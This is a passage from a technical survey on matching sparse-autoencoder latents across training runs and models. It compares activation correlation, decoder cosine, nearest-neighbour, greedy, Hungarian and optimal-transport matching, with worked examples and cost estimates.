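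$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

The two sides give the same reconstruction with the same number of active latents on every input, so a TopK SAE, whose loss measures only reconstruction, has the same loss for both. The parent latents of two such dictionaries have the same decoder vector and fire on the same tokens with different strengths. The child latents' activations correlate perfectly, but if $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular and $\lambda = 1$, their decoder vectors have a cosine of only 0.71.

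Keeping the magnitudes also requires a choice about how to treat zeros. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, correlates activations over all positions, including those where only one of the two activations is non-zero. The latents disagree at those positions. If the first pair in the table had equal activations on its 80 shared tokens, dropping all other positions would hide the 40 tokens on which only one latent fires.

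The cosine between two latents' activations, taken over all tokens, is an alternative to the correlation. The two measures hardly differ for rare latents, because the mean activations are close to zero, but they can differ a lot for frequent latents. For example, two independent latents that each fire on half of all tokens, always at strength 1, have a correlation of 0 and a cosine of 0.5.

For image models, *Beyond SAEs* uses a coarser version. It averages each latent's activation over the sampled patches of an image, which gives one number per image, and takes the cosine between the resulting profiles, or footprints. A latent for dogs' ears and one for dogs' tails could have similar footprints but almost no correlation across patches. In a similar example from the paper, several latents in one dictionary respond to different aspects of beer, such as bottle necks and bubbles, and the sets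 of images that activate them have Jaccard overlaps of 0.36 to 0.57. The paper treats these as separate concepts, so an overlap of that size between latents from different runs wouldn't show that they represent the same concept.

### Rare latents, the choice of text and competition

For a rare latent, a correlation computed over a million tokens depends on only a handful of firings, so the estimate can be imprecise despite the large sample. Suppose run B's latent fires on 80% of the tokens on which run A's does. Estimated from 100 independent firings of run A's latent, that share has a standard error of 0.04. With ten firings, the standard error is 0.13, which is enough to move a pair across a matching threshold in either direction. Firings also tend to cluster, so a hundred in a single document about one subject are closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

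Very rare latents can even match perfectly by chance. Suppose 3,000 latents in run B each fire exactly once in a sample of 30,000 tokens. A latent in run A that also fires once, on an unrelated token, has about a 10% chance of firing on the same token as one of them, which would give a correlation of exactly 1. SharedSAE's comparison of separately trained dictionaries therefore requires both latents to fire at least ten times. This makes a high correlation by chance very unlikely, but the standard error of 0.13 remains.

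Activation correlation also depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose one latent fires on all German and another fires on all legal writing. If the only German and the only legal writing in a sample are the same 1,000 tokens of German legislation, the two latents fire on identical tokens and correlate at 1. Adding 3,000 tokens of German novels lowers the correlation to 0.5, even though neither SAE has changed. The cosine similarity between their decoder vectors would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the text. A paper that reports an activation correlation therefore needs to name the text and the number of tokens.

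In a TopK SAE, a latent's activation depends on its competitors as well as on the input. Suppose a latent has the same encoder vector and bias in both runs and reaches a value of 1.5 on some token before the selection. In run A the smallest value that survives is 1.4, so the latent stays active. In run B another latent responds strongly to that token and raises the smallest surviving value to 1.6, so the same latent is inactive. BatchTopK, which selects the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, adds a dependence on the other inputs in the batch unless the evaluation replaces the selection with a fixed threshold. Correlating the values before selection would remove the competition. But those values are linear in the input, so their correlation is

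$$\frac{e_i^\top \Sigma\, e_j}{\sqrt{(e_i^\top \Sigma\, e_i)(e_j^\top \Sigma\, e_j)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's activations. This compares the two encoder vectors, weighted by how much the activations vary in each direction. It no longer measures whether the latents fire on the same tokens.

A poor encoder also lowers activation correlation, even when the dictionary is good. *Beyond SAEs* tested this on synthetic data with 3,072 known directions in 768 dimensions and about 60 active at a time. A ReLU SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with a mean cosine of 0.983, but its activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.833. Keeping the decoder fixed and solving for the best activations on each input separately raised the correlation to 0.975. With 12,288 true directions, a TopK SAE failed to learn the dictionary (mean cosine 0.181), and the same procedure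 left the correlation at 0.023. Low activation correlation between two runs could therefore come from different dictionaries or from encoders that infer activations poorly for similar dictionaries, and one needs the decoder cosine to tell these cases apart.

### Matching CLIP dictionaries two ways

Matching latents by their activations instead of their decoder vectors might change which latents get paired, and so change every score computed on the pairs. *Beyond SAEs* tests this on CLIP ViT-B/16, an image model, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents with about 128 active at a time and three seeds per method. The paper matches latents one to one, once by the absolute cosine of their decoder vectors and once by the cosine of their footprints over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. It then scores each set of pairs by decoder cosine, footprint cosine, and the Pearson correlation of activations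 across sampled tokens. It calls the average of these correlations MCC.

The test covers seven methods: ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs; Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input from nested parts of the dictionary; MP-SAE, which picks latents one at a time based on the part of the input not yet reconstructed; iSAE, a TopK variant that allows negative activations; and ConSDL, the paper's own method, which replaces the encoder with an optimisation for each input. The table lists them from highest to lowest activation correlation. Each cell gives the result from decoder matching before the slash and the result from footprint matching after it.

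| Method | Activation correlation | Decoder cosine | Footprint cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.744 / 0.745 | 0.780 / 0.769 | 0.838 / 0.844 |
| iSAE | 0.588 / 0.588 | 0.683 / 0.658 | 0.624 / 0.634 |
| TopK | 0.499 / 0.498 | 0.558 / 0.525 | 0.696 / 0.715 |
| BatchTopK | 0.437 / 0.458 | 0.480 / 0.428 | 0.524 / 0.575 |
| ReLU | 0.417 / 0.416 | 0.525 / 0.496 | 0.595 / 0.615 |
| MP-SAE | 0.276 / 0.288 | 0.694 / 0.644 | 0.653 / 0.672 |
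| Matryoshka | 0.184 / 0.199 | 0.271 / 0.189 | 0.243 / 0.290 |

The paper concludes that the methods rank the same under both matchings, which is true except that MP-SAE and iSAE swap places on decoder cosine. MP-SAE is ahead under decoder matching (0.694 vs. 0.683) and behind under footprint matching (0.644 vs. 0.658).

Each matching gives higher values on the similarity it maximises. Activation correlation is the fairest measure for comparing them, since neither matching maximises it, and it changes by at most 0.021 for any method. Matryoshka's decoder cosine changes most, falling from 0.271 to 0.189. Its dictionaries agree least between seeds, so many of its latents probably have no counterpart. Each matching must still pair these latents, and the pairs depend on which similarity it maximises. Similar averages don't prove that the two matchings contain the same pairs, but for the more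 consistent methods they probably mostly do.

The choice of similarity metric affects the comparison far more than the choice of matching method. MP-SAE ranks second by decoder cosine under decoder matching but sixth of seven by activation correlation, at 0.276. It ranks far above TopK by the first metric and far below it by the second, because its decoder vectors recur across seeds but its activations on the same input do not.

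The experiment covers one model and one dictionary size, and the paper uses decoder matching everywhere else to avoid passes over the data. Results on other models suggest that the gap between decoder cosine and activation correlation varies in size and direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) reports a mean decoder cosine of 0.41 and a mean Pearson correlation of 0.48 across ten pairs of SAEs after one-to-one matching. But on CLIP, the decoder cosine was higher than the correlation for every method under decoder matching.

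Peng and colleagues compare SAEs of different sizes rather than different seeds, matching latents by decoder cosine similarity or activation correlation with a threshold of 0.7 for each measure. They trained the SAEs on text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent a whole text, and measured the share of latents in a 4,096-latent SAE that had a match in each of five larger ones. On Google's gemini-embedding-2, the share was 72.6% by decoder cosine and 59.7% by activation correlation. On llama-embed-nemotron-8b, it was 69.4% and 66.4%. Switching from decoder cosine to activation correlation lowers the share by 13 percentage points on one model and three on the other, so no standard correction could convert one kind of figure into the other.

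### Matching across different base models

Decoder vectors cannot be compared directly when two SAEs read from different language models, because the vectors belong to unrelated spaces, even if both spaces have the same number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues therefore matched latents by activation in 2023, when they compared two one-layer transformers that differed in random seed. For each latent in an SAE trained on one transformer, they found the most correlated latent in an SAE trained on the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they applied the same procedure to the transformers' neurons, so the SAE latents were considerably more alike across the two models. The 0.72 reflects any difference between the transformers as well as between the SAE runs. Bricken and colleagues suggested that poorly matched latents might reflect either a different way of splitting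 a concept or a concept that only one model had learned. Several latents could share a partner, so the median is not directly comparable with one-to-one averages such as those for CLIP.

They also checked whether latents that fire together have the same effect on the model's output. To do this, they correlated the latents' logit weights between models. A latent's logit weights are the amounts by which it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. These correlations were much weaker than the activation correlations. A pair of latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of 0.23. Another pair, which fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-weight correlation. Both latents in that pair strongly predicted the full stop that follows the abbreviation.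 The disagreement came from the thousands of other tokens, whose weights were small and looked like noise.

To discount that noise, they multiplied each activation by the latent's logit weight for the token that actually came next and correlated the products. These correlations agreed well with the activation correlations, so they concluded that activation correlation was a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in their one-layer models. The shortcut depends on that setting because a latent in a one-layer model acts almost directly on the output. In a deeper model, later layers transform what a latent adds, so its logit weights are a less reliable measure of its effect.

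Later studies extended the approach to larger models. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares two language models, Pythia, which is a transformer, and Mamba, which is a state space model. Both have 768-dimensional activations, and each SAE has 24,576 latents. For each Pythia latent, the paper records the highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens of web text, and calls this the max pairwise Pearson correlation. The score is directional because the Mamba latent that best matches a Pythia latent may itself correlate more strongly with a different Pythia latent. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) instead uses the Jaccard overlap of firing patterns over ten million tokens to find specific contexts in which the two architectures diverge. As the earlier example showed, the two papers' scores would differ even for the same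 pair of latents.

Matching by tokens requires both models to tokenize text the same way. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, therefore compared only models with a shared tokenizer, such as Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B. They paired each latent with its most correlated counterpart, then used measures that ignore rotation to test whether the paired decoder vectors had a similar arrangement in the two models. Any error in the pairing carried over into the result because it changed which vectors they compared.

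Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. A latent as rare as the one for PLOS ONE, which fires on 0.02% of tokens in its own training data, would fire about six times in 30,000 tokens and possibly never in text with few citations. They report that their results didn't change drastically with other datasets and token counts. They discarded pairs whose strongest tokens were padding, spaces or punctuation, which raised the similarity scores significantly in the case of punctuation. They also kept only pairs with at least one strong token in common and, in their main results, removed latents that shared a partner. The scores therefore apply only to the part of the two dictionaries that matched well and don't measure the overlap between the whole dictionaries. Sets of pairs with a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 could still score low on the rotation-invariant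 measure, so a good match in activations did not guarantee a similar arrangement of decoder vectors. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies the same method to models of different sizes.

SharedSAE uses the best match between separately trained dictionaries as a control for its single shared one. Latents can share partners, so the control is an upper bound on what any one-to-one matching could achieve, because no assigned partner can be more correlated with a latent than its best match. This is a sensible control because it favours the method that SharedSAE is compared against.

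Peng and colleagues avoid the tokenizer problem because their SAEs have one activation per text rather than one per token. The two embedding models they compare have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so the SAEs' decoder vectors can't be compared directly. They found 11,000 matches with a correlation of at least 0.7 and 27,000 with at least 0.5 between SAEs with 131,072 latents each, or about 8% and 21% of the latents. The matched latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

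## Nearest-neighbour pairing and one-to-one assignment

Whichever similarity fills the matrix $S$, one still has to decide which latents to pair. The common rules give different answers even on a matrix small enough to work through by hand:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.72 & 0.10 \\ 0.90 & 0.20 & 0.15 \\ 0.05 & 0.10 & 0.30 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are A1, A2 and A3, and the columns are B1, B2 and B3. A1 and A2 both resemble B1 closely, and A1 is also fairly similar to B2. A3 and B3 have no close counterpart, and their highest similarity, 0.30, is with each other.

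### Nearest neighbours and MMCS

Nearest-neighbour pairing takes the largest entry in each row. A1 and A2 both get B1, A3 gets B3, and no latent gets B2. The mean of these largest entries is the MMCS,

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i=1}^{n_A} \max_j s_{ij},$$

where $n_A$ is the number of latents in run A. Here it is $(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30)/3 = 0.72$. Starting from run B means taking the largest entry in each column instead, and the mean of 0.95, 0.72 and 0.30 is 0.66. The score drops because A2 has a close neighbour in run B, at 0.90, while B2's best neighbour in run A reaches only 0.72. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* avoids the problem by averaging the two directions, which would give 0.69 here.

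Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published by the AI safety company in December 2022, deliberately averaged over the true directions when it used MMCS to test SAEs on artificial data where those directions were known. For each true direction, the score uses the cosine similarity of the most similar learned decoder vector. Learned vectors that are not the nearest neighbour of any true direction have no effect, so a dictionary containing every true direction plus any number of useless vectors scores 1. In Conjecture's experiments, the score fell only slowly as the learned dictionary grew to eight times the size of the true one. Averaging over the learned vectors would have penalised the extra vectors.

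When both dictionaries are learned, there is no obvious direction in which to compute MMCS. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compares standard SAEs with "end-to-end" SAEs, which learn to preserve the language model's output rather than to reconstruct its activations. It plots each latent's maximum cosine similarity to the latents of another SAE, trained either with a different seed or by a different method. A commenter on a forum post about the paper tried to reproduce the plots and noticed that the result depended on which SAE's latents the maximum was taken over. In the commenter's one-dimensional example, the dictionaries are $\{1, 1\}$ and $\{1, -1\}$, and the MMCS is 1 from the first to the second but 0 from the second to the first.

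The direction of matching matters most when several latents in one SAE are close to a single latent in the other. If four standard latents are close to one end-to-end latent, matching from standard to end-to-end counts four good matches, while matching the other way counts one. The SAEs that Braun and colleagues compared also differed in size, with about 26,000 live latents in the standard SAE and 22,000 and 15,000 in the two end-to-end variants, so the two directions average over different numbers of latents. In reply to the commenter, one of the team agreed that the plots double count, but did not think it obvious that a single summary number should avoid this. The commenter's check with one-to-one matching supported the same conclusion as the original plots, as did a later comparison of encoder vectors and activations across seeds. The paper's claim that purely end-to-end SAEs differ more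 between seeds therefore doesn't depend on the double counting.

Paulo and Belrose object to MMCS because it allows many-to-one pairs. A cosine threshold doesn't prevent them. Suppose run A has two latents with perpendicular decoder vectors, one for red things and one for round things, and run B has a single latent whose decoder vector points halfway between them. Its cosine with each of A's latents is $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$, so both pairs pass the usual threshold of 0.7, although run B has merged the two features. A threshold of 0.95 would rule out this case, because two latents that share a partner would need a cosine of at least 0.80 with each other.

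### Mutual nearest neighbours and greedy pairing

The fastest way to remove shared partners is to keep a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour. In the example, A1 and B1 are a mutual pair, and so are A3 and B3. A2's nearest neighbour is B1, but B1's is A1, so A2 and B2 stay unpaired. The result is the same whichever run one starts from. This method usually leaves some latents unpaired, so an average over mutual pairs excludes the latents that are hardest to match. In the example, the average over the two mutual pairs is 0.625.

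Greedy pairing also matches latents that the mutual rule leaves unpaired. It takes the largest entry in the matrix, removes that row and column, and repeats. In the example, it pairs A1–B1 (0.95), then A3–B3 (0.30), and finally A2–B2 (0.20), for a mean similarity of 0.48. Greedy pairing includes every mutual pair because a mutual pair's similarity is the largest in its row and column, so neither latent can be paired with another first.

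The weakness of greedy pairing is that an early choice can be expensive later. Taking A1–B1 at 0.95 costs A2 its only good partner. When no similarity is negative, the damage has a limit. Each pair that greedy pairing takes can block at most two pairs of the best possible assignment, neither of them more similar than the pair it took, so the greedy total is at least half the best total. It can come close to that limit. In the matrix

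$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.79 \\ 0.79 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

greedy pairing takes the 0.80 and is left with 0, whereas the other pairing has a total of 1.58.

### Optimal one-to-one assignment

The linear assignment problem asks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For two runs with $n$ latents each, it asks for the permutation $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{i\,\pi(i)} .$$

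Paulo and Belrose write the same problem with a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. If $S$ is the matrix of decoder cosines, they look for the $P$ that maximises $\mathrm{tr}(P^\top S)$, the sum of the entries of $S$ that $P$ selects.

Trying all $n!$ permutations is infeasible for any realistic dictionary. In 1955 Harold Kuhn published an efficient method, which he named the Hungarian method after the nationality of Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry, two mathematicians whose work it builds on. The method assigns a number $u_i$ to each row and a number $v_j$ to each column so that $u_i + v_j \ge s_{ij}$ for every pair. A one-to-one pairing uses each row and each column exactly once, so its total similarity cannot exceed the sum of all the $u_i$ and $v_j$. The method lowers this upper bound until a pairing reaches it, and that pairing is optimal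 because no other pairing can exceed the bound.

1. Set each $u_i$ to the largest entry in its row, which gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, and set each $v_j$ to zero. The bound is 2.15.
2. Find the pairs that meet the bound exactly, so that $u_i + v_j = s_{ij}$. These are A1–B1, A2–B1 and A3–B3. They contain no complete one-to-one pairing, because A1 and A2 both have only B1.
3. Lower $u_1$ and $u_2$ and raise $v_1$ by the same amount until a new pair meets the bound. The closest candidate is A1–B2, which needs a change of $0.95 - 0.72 = 0.23$. Now $u = (0.72, 0.67, 0.30)$ and $v = (0.23, 0, 0)$. Two numbers fell and one rose, so the bound drops by 0.23 to 1.92.
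4. Look again for a complete pairing. A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 all meet the bound, and their similarities add up to $0.72 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.92$. The pairing is optimal, with a mean of 0.64.

A large matrix needs many rounds of steps 2 and 3. The starting bound in step 1 is the MMCS multiplied by the number of latents, so for dictionaries of equal size, the mean after optimal matching cannot exceed the MMCS in either direction. In the example, that mean is 0.64, and the MMCS is 0.72 in one direction and 0.66 in the other.

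| Rule | Pairs | Mean similarity | Latents matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from A | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.72 | 2 of 3 |
| Nearest neighbour, from B | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A3 | 0.66 | 2 of 3 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 0.625 (two pairs) | 1 of 3 |
| Greedy | A1–B1, A3–B3, A2–B2 | 0.48 | 1 of 3 |
| Hungarian | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.64 | 2 of 3 |

The Hungarian rule does not match A1 with B1, although they are the most similar pair in the matrix. This lowers the similarity of A1's match by 0.23 but raises that of A2's match from 0.20 to 0.90. The result is suitable when the goal is the best overall agreement between the dictionaries, but it is misleading for finding which latent of run B corresponds to A1, since B1 is the natural answer.

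Maximising total similarity also doesn't always maximise the number of matches above a threshold. In the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

the diagonal has the higher total, 1.45 against 1.42, but only one of its pairs passes 0.7, while both pairs pass in the alternative. To get the largest possible number of matches, one can replace every similarity of at least 0.7 by 1 and all others by 0 before solving the assignment.

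A one-to-one pairing can put one SAE's latents in the order of the other's, which nearest-neighbour pairing can't do. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) matches dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, then measures the mean absolute cosine similarity of the matched decoder vectors. It also compares the activations on each input, using the overlap between the sets of active latents and the distance between the activation vectors. Comparing whole activation vectors requires each latent to have exactly one position in the other SAE's order.

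### Partners for latents that have none

Hungarian matching gives every latent a partner, even one whose feature the other run never learned. In the example, A3 and B3 end up together at 0.30 because nothing else is left. On a pair of real SAEs, Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations paired with one for single characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Their similarity was 0.10. Another pair, at 0.27, joined a latent for definite articles and similar common words in legal text to one for punctuation. (They chose both examples for the contrast between a good explanation in one run and a poor one in the other, so the pairs aren't typical.)

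A shared fraction excludes such pairs by applying a threshold, but a mean includes them all. *PhysSAE* (2026) trains three SAEs on each of several physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations, and reports a mean cosine of about 0.35 after Hungarian matching. The paper interprets this as different seeds finding "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same space. The mean alone can't establish that, because it would be 0.35 if 35% of the latents recurred exactly and the rest had a similarity of zero, and also if every latent had a weak counterpart at 0.35. It might even be due to chance, depending on the size of the network. With 512 random latents in 64 dimensions, the average nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.37, and one-to-one pairs would score slightly less. Chance affects a shared fraction less, because random latents almost never reach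 a cosine of 0.7 at the usual dimensions.

When a latent has no good match, the partner it is assigned may also mean very little. If thousands of latents lack a counterpart, many different assignments have almost the same total similarity, so a slight change in one SAE can reshuffle their pairings. One remedy is to set all similarities below the threshold to zero before solving the assignment, and to treat any pair with zero similarity as unmatched. Weak pairs then cannot affect which strong pairs the algorithm selects.

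### How much the choice matters for trained dictionaries

The rules disagree on the example because A1 and A2 compete for the same partner. Without such competition, they all agree. Suppose every latent has a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.9 and a similarity of at most 0.5 with everything else. The counterpart is then the nearest neighbour in both directions, greedy pairing takes these pairs first, and any other assignment has a lower total. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar argument in a proof. It assumes that, as the training data grows, the encoder and decoder vectors of each run approach the same set of well-separated features. Small errors then can't change the optimal assignment, so the probability that the encoder and decoder matchings agree tends to one.

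Real dictionaries meet this condition only in part, but apparently well enough that the choice of rule makes little difference. Using a strict rule, Paulo and Belrose classed 42% of latents as shared between two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. When they used maximum cosine similarity in place of the Hungarian algorithm, the shared fraction was "essentially unchanged". For the vast majority of latents, the Hungarian partner was as similar as the nearest neighbour. Where the nearest neighbour was closer, it already had another partner. The mean scores under both rules fell with more latents and with more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. The mean maximum similarity was only slightly higher throughout.

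*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour and lets several latents share the same neighbour, because this takes much less computation than one-to-one matching and gives a stability estimate for each latent. As a check, the paper also ran Hungarian matching, which is one-to-one, and compared the two sets of matched latents. Their intersection over union was 0.978 ± 0.001. A latent whose one-to-one partner reaches the 0.7 similarity threshold must also have a nearest neighbour that reaches it, so the Hungarian set should lie inside the nearest-neighbour set, and about 2% of the matched latents lose their match under one-to-one matching. In the paper's main experiment, a latent recurred in 75% of the other runs on average. If the check used the same SAEs, one-to-one matching would lower that to about 73%.

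Both checks compare runs with the same number of latents, at a similarity cut-off of 0.7. A latent whose closest match is assigned to another latent usually had only a mediocre similarity to that match, so a cut-off hides most of the differences between matching rules. These differences could be larger when one run merges features that the other keeps separate, or when the dictionaries differ in size.

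### The cost of an exact assignment

The time needed to solve the assignment exactly grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI found that SciPy's solver took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for SAEs with 131,000 latents, and could not handle larger SAEs with its setup. Much of that memory probably held the matrix. At eight bytes per entry, one copy takes 137 GB, so two copies would account for most of the 300 GB. The other rows in the table extrapolate from EleutherAI's time using the cubic growth rate. They are only rough estimates because running time also depends on the matrix.

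| Latents per run | One copy of the matrix | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2 GB | 1 minute |
| 32,768 | 9 GB | 7.5 minutes |
| 131,072 | 137 GB | 8 hours (EleutherAI's figure) |
| 262,144 | 550 GB | 2.7 days |
| 16.8 million | 2.3 million GB | 1,900 years |

The last row is about the size of the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, so exact matching is infeasible at that size. Finding nearest neighbours for 131,072 latents in 768 dimensions takes about 13 trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds without storing the whole similarity matrix.

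Matching time also grows with the number of runs. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, which makes 36 pairs, each matched once on the encoder and once on the decoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* has 96 runs of 16,384 latents in its main experiment. Matching all 4,560 pairs would take about three days at a minute each.

Papers usually refer to "the Hungarian algorithm", but SciPy uses a modified version of a later algorithm by Jonker and Volgenant. Both find the same highest total, so the pairs can differ only when several assignments tie for that total.

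Matching only part of each dictionary saves time but can make the measured overlap far too low. The forum commenter ran the Hungarian algorithm on the first 10,000 of about 40,000 latents. If both dictionaries are cut this way, about three quarters of the remaining latents lose their true counterpart, because a latent's position in one run is unrelated to its counterpart's position in the other. It is safer to keep all latents but only a few candidates for each. Some solvers accept a list of allowed pairs instead of a full matrix, and listing ten nearest neighbours for each of 131,072 latents takes 1.3 million entries instead of 17 billion. Such a list may not contain a complete one-to-one pairing, in which case some latents remain unmatched. This is an advantage if they have no real counterpart.

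Fixing some pairs in advance and solving only for the rest also reduces computation, and the result is still optimal. Suppose that no similarity is negative, as with absolute cosines, and that the similarity between A's latent $i$ and B's latent $j$ is more than twice any other entry in its row or column. An optimal assignment must then contain that pair, because if it gave the two latents other partners, pairing $i$ with $j$ and their former partners with each other would raise the total. If half of the latents can be fixed this way, a cubic-time solver needs an eighth of the time for the rest.

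### Dictionaries of unequal size

When run A has more latents than run B, a one-to-one pairing leaves some of A's latents unpaired. SciPy's solver accepts the resulting rectangular matrix and pairs as many latents as the smaller dictionary has. The fraction of latents matched then depends on which dictionary's size is the denominator. If every latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents has its own exact counterpart in an SAE with 32,768, the overlap is 100% of the smaller dictionary but only 12.5% of the larger. A paper that reports a single overlap between SAEs of different sizes has to state which denominator it uses.

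Conjecture always compared the smaller dictionary to the larger one, so dead or duplicate latents in the larger dictionary don't count. Its researchers hoped the comparison would reveal the right dictionary size. They reasoned that only one dictionary is right, so two dictionaries that are both large enough should contain the same true directions, while one that is too small should learn mixtures and score lower. The mean score can still hide two distinct groups of latents. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early forum post, describes latents whose maximum cosine to a larger dictionary clusters near 0.3 and near 1, so a mean of 0.65 would describe almost none of them.

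Larger SAEs also tend to divide a broad latent into several specific ones. If a small SAE has a latent for dogs and a large one has separate latents for dog breeds and dog food, one-to-one matching can pair the dog latent with only one of them, and the other counts as new or gets an unrelated partner. The same can happen between runs of equal size. Li therefore tests replacing a latent with a combination of latents from the other run, as well as with its single match. One method adds up to eight latents, each time choosing the one that brings the sum closest to the original latent's contribution to the activations. The other uses ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large weights, to fit a weighted sum of all the other run's latents. Both can represent a split, which a single pair cannot, but regression over thousands of latents may also reproduce a latent that has no real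 counterpart, so it needs to be tested on data not used in the fit, as Li does.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport generalises one-to-one assignment by letting a latent have fractions of several partners. Each latent $i$ in run A gets a mass $a_i$, each latent $j$ in run B a mass $b_j$, and both sets of masses add up to 1. A transport plan $T$ states how much mass goes from each $i$ to each $j$. The best plan maximises

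$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, s_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = b_j, \quad T_{ij} \ge 0 .$$

If both runs have $n$ latents of mass $1/n$, some optimal plan is a one-to-one pairing, so the method gives the same score as the Hungarian algorithm. It becomes useful when the SAEs have different numbers of latents. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for dogs and the other has two narrower ones, each with a cosine of 0.8 to the first. The plan sends half of the first latent's mass to each of the two and scores 0.8, whereas one-to-one assignment would match one and leave the other unmatched. Masses can also reflect how often each latent is active, so that rare latents count for less.

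Basic optimal transport shares the Hungarian algorithm's main fault. It must move all the mass, so a latent with no counterpart still gets a partner. Unbalanced variants can leave mass unmatched for a fixed penalty. Many implementations also add a term that spreads each latent's mass over more partners. This makes the problem much faster to solve but the matches less distinct, and the score then also depends on the amount of spreading.

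Optimal transport can also measure the similarity between latents instead of choosing the pairs. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, describe each latent by the activation vectors on which it is active, weighted by how strongly it responds to each. If a latent's activations are 3 on one token and 1 on another, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. They project these collections of points into a shared space and compare two latents by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one collection must move to turn it into the other. They use this distance to match latents across the layers of a model, where decoder vectors are hard to compare directly. Like activation correlation, it would compare latents from two runs on the same layer by which inputs activate them rather than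 by what they add to the reconstruction. But two latents that are active on different tokens with similar activation vectors could be close under this distance, whereas their activation correlation would be near zero.

*Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous manuscript under review in 2026, uses optimal transport to match latents across seeds. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the manuscript compares cosine and optimal-transport matchers by measuring the effects of removing latents and of substituting one for another.

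## The mean correlation coefficient

Song and colleagues call their score, the mean absolute cosine after one-to-one matching, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They took it from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods that recover separate signals from mixtures of them, and cite a 2000 article on ICA by Hyvärinen and Oja. The usual example is recovering each speaker's voice in a room where several microphones each record a different mixture of the voices.

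When independent component analysis (ICA) separates recordings of mixed voices, it cannot determine the order, loudness or sign of the voices. For example, if one voice is twice as loud but its share in every mixture is half as large, the recordings stay the same. To score the method, a researcher mixes known voices, runs ICA, and correlates each recovered signal with each true voice over time. Suppose the first recovered signal has correlations of 0.05 and $-0.98$ with the two true voices, and the second has 0.96 and 0.10. Ignoring signs, the best one-to-one pairing matches the first signal with the second voice and the second signal with the first voice. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average of 0.98 and 0.96, or 0.97.

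The problem is similar for an SAE. Its latent activations correspond to the voices, and its decoder vectors describe how they mix. In ICA, the score is used to compare the signals, but Song and colleagues use it to compare decoder vectors.

### The formula

For two dictionaries with $n_A$ and $n_B$ latents, let $n$ be the smaller of the two numbers. Then

$$\mathrm{MCC}(D^A, D^B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|d_i^A \cdot d_j^B|}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert\,\lVert d_j^B\rVert},$$

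where $M$ ranges over all sets of $n$ pairs that use no latent twice. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best set. Searching over pairings makes the order of the latents irrelevant, dividing by the lengths removes their scale, and the absolute value removes their sign. For dictionaries of equal size, the MCC is therefore 1 exactly when one is a reordered and rescaled copy of the other.

"Correlation" is a loose name for this quantity. The cosine between two decoder vectors equals the correlation between their coordinates only if each vector's coordinates have mean zero. The cosine also compares the vectors across the $m$ dimensions of the activation space, whereas the correlation in ICA compares signals across data.

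Song and colleagues use the formula in two ways. The pairwise version, PW-MCC, compares two learned dictionaries of the same size, so every latent contributes to the mean. With more than two runs, they average it over all pairs. The ground-truth version, GT-MCC, compares a learned dictionary with the true one, which is possible only on artificial data.

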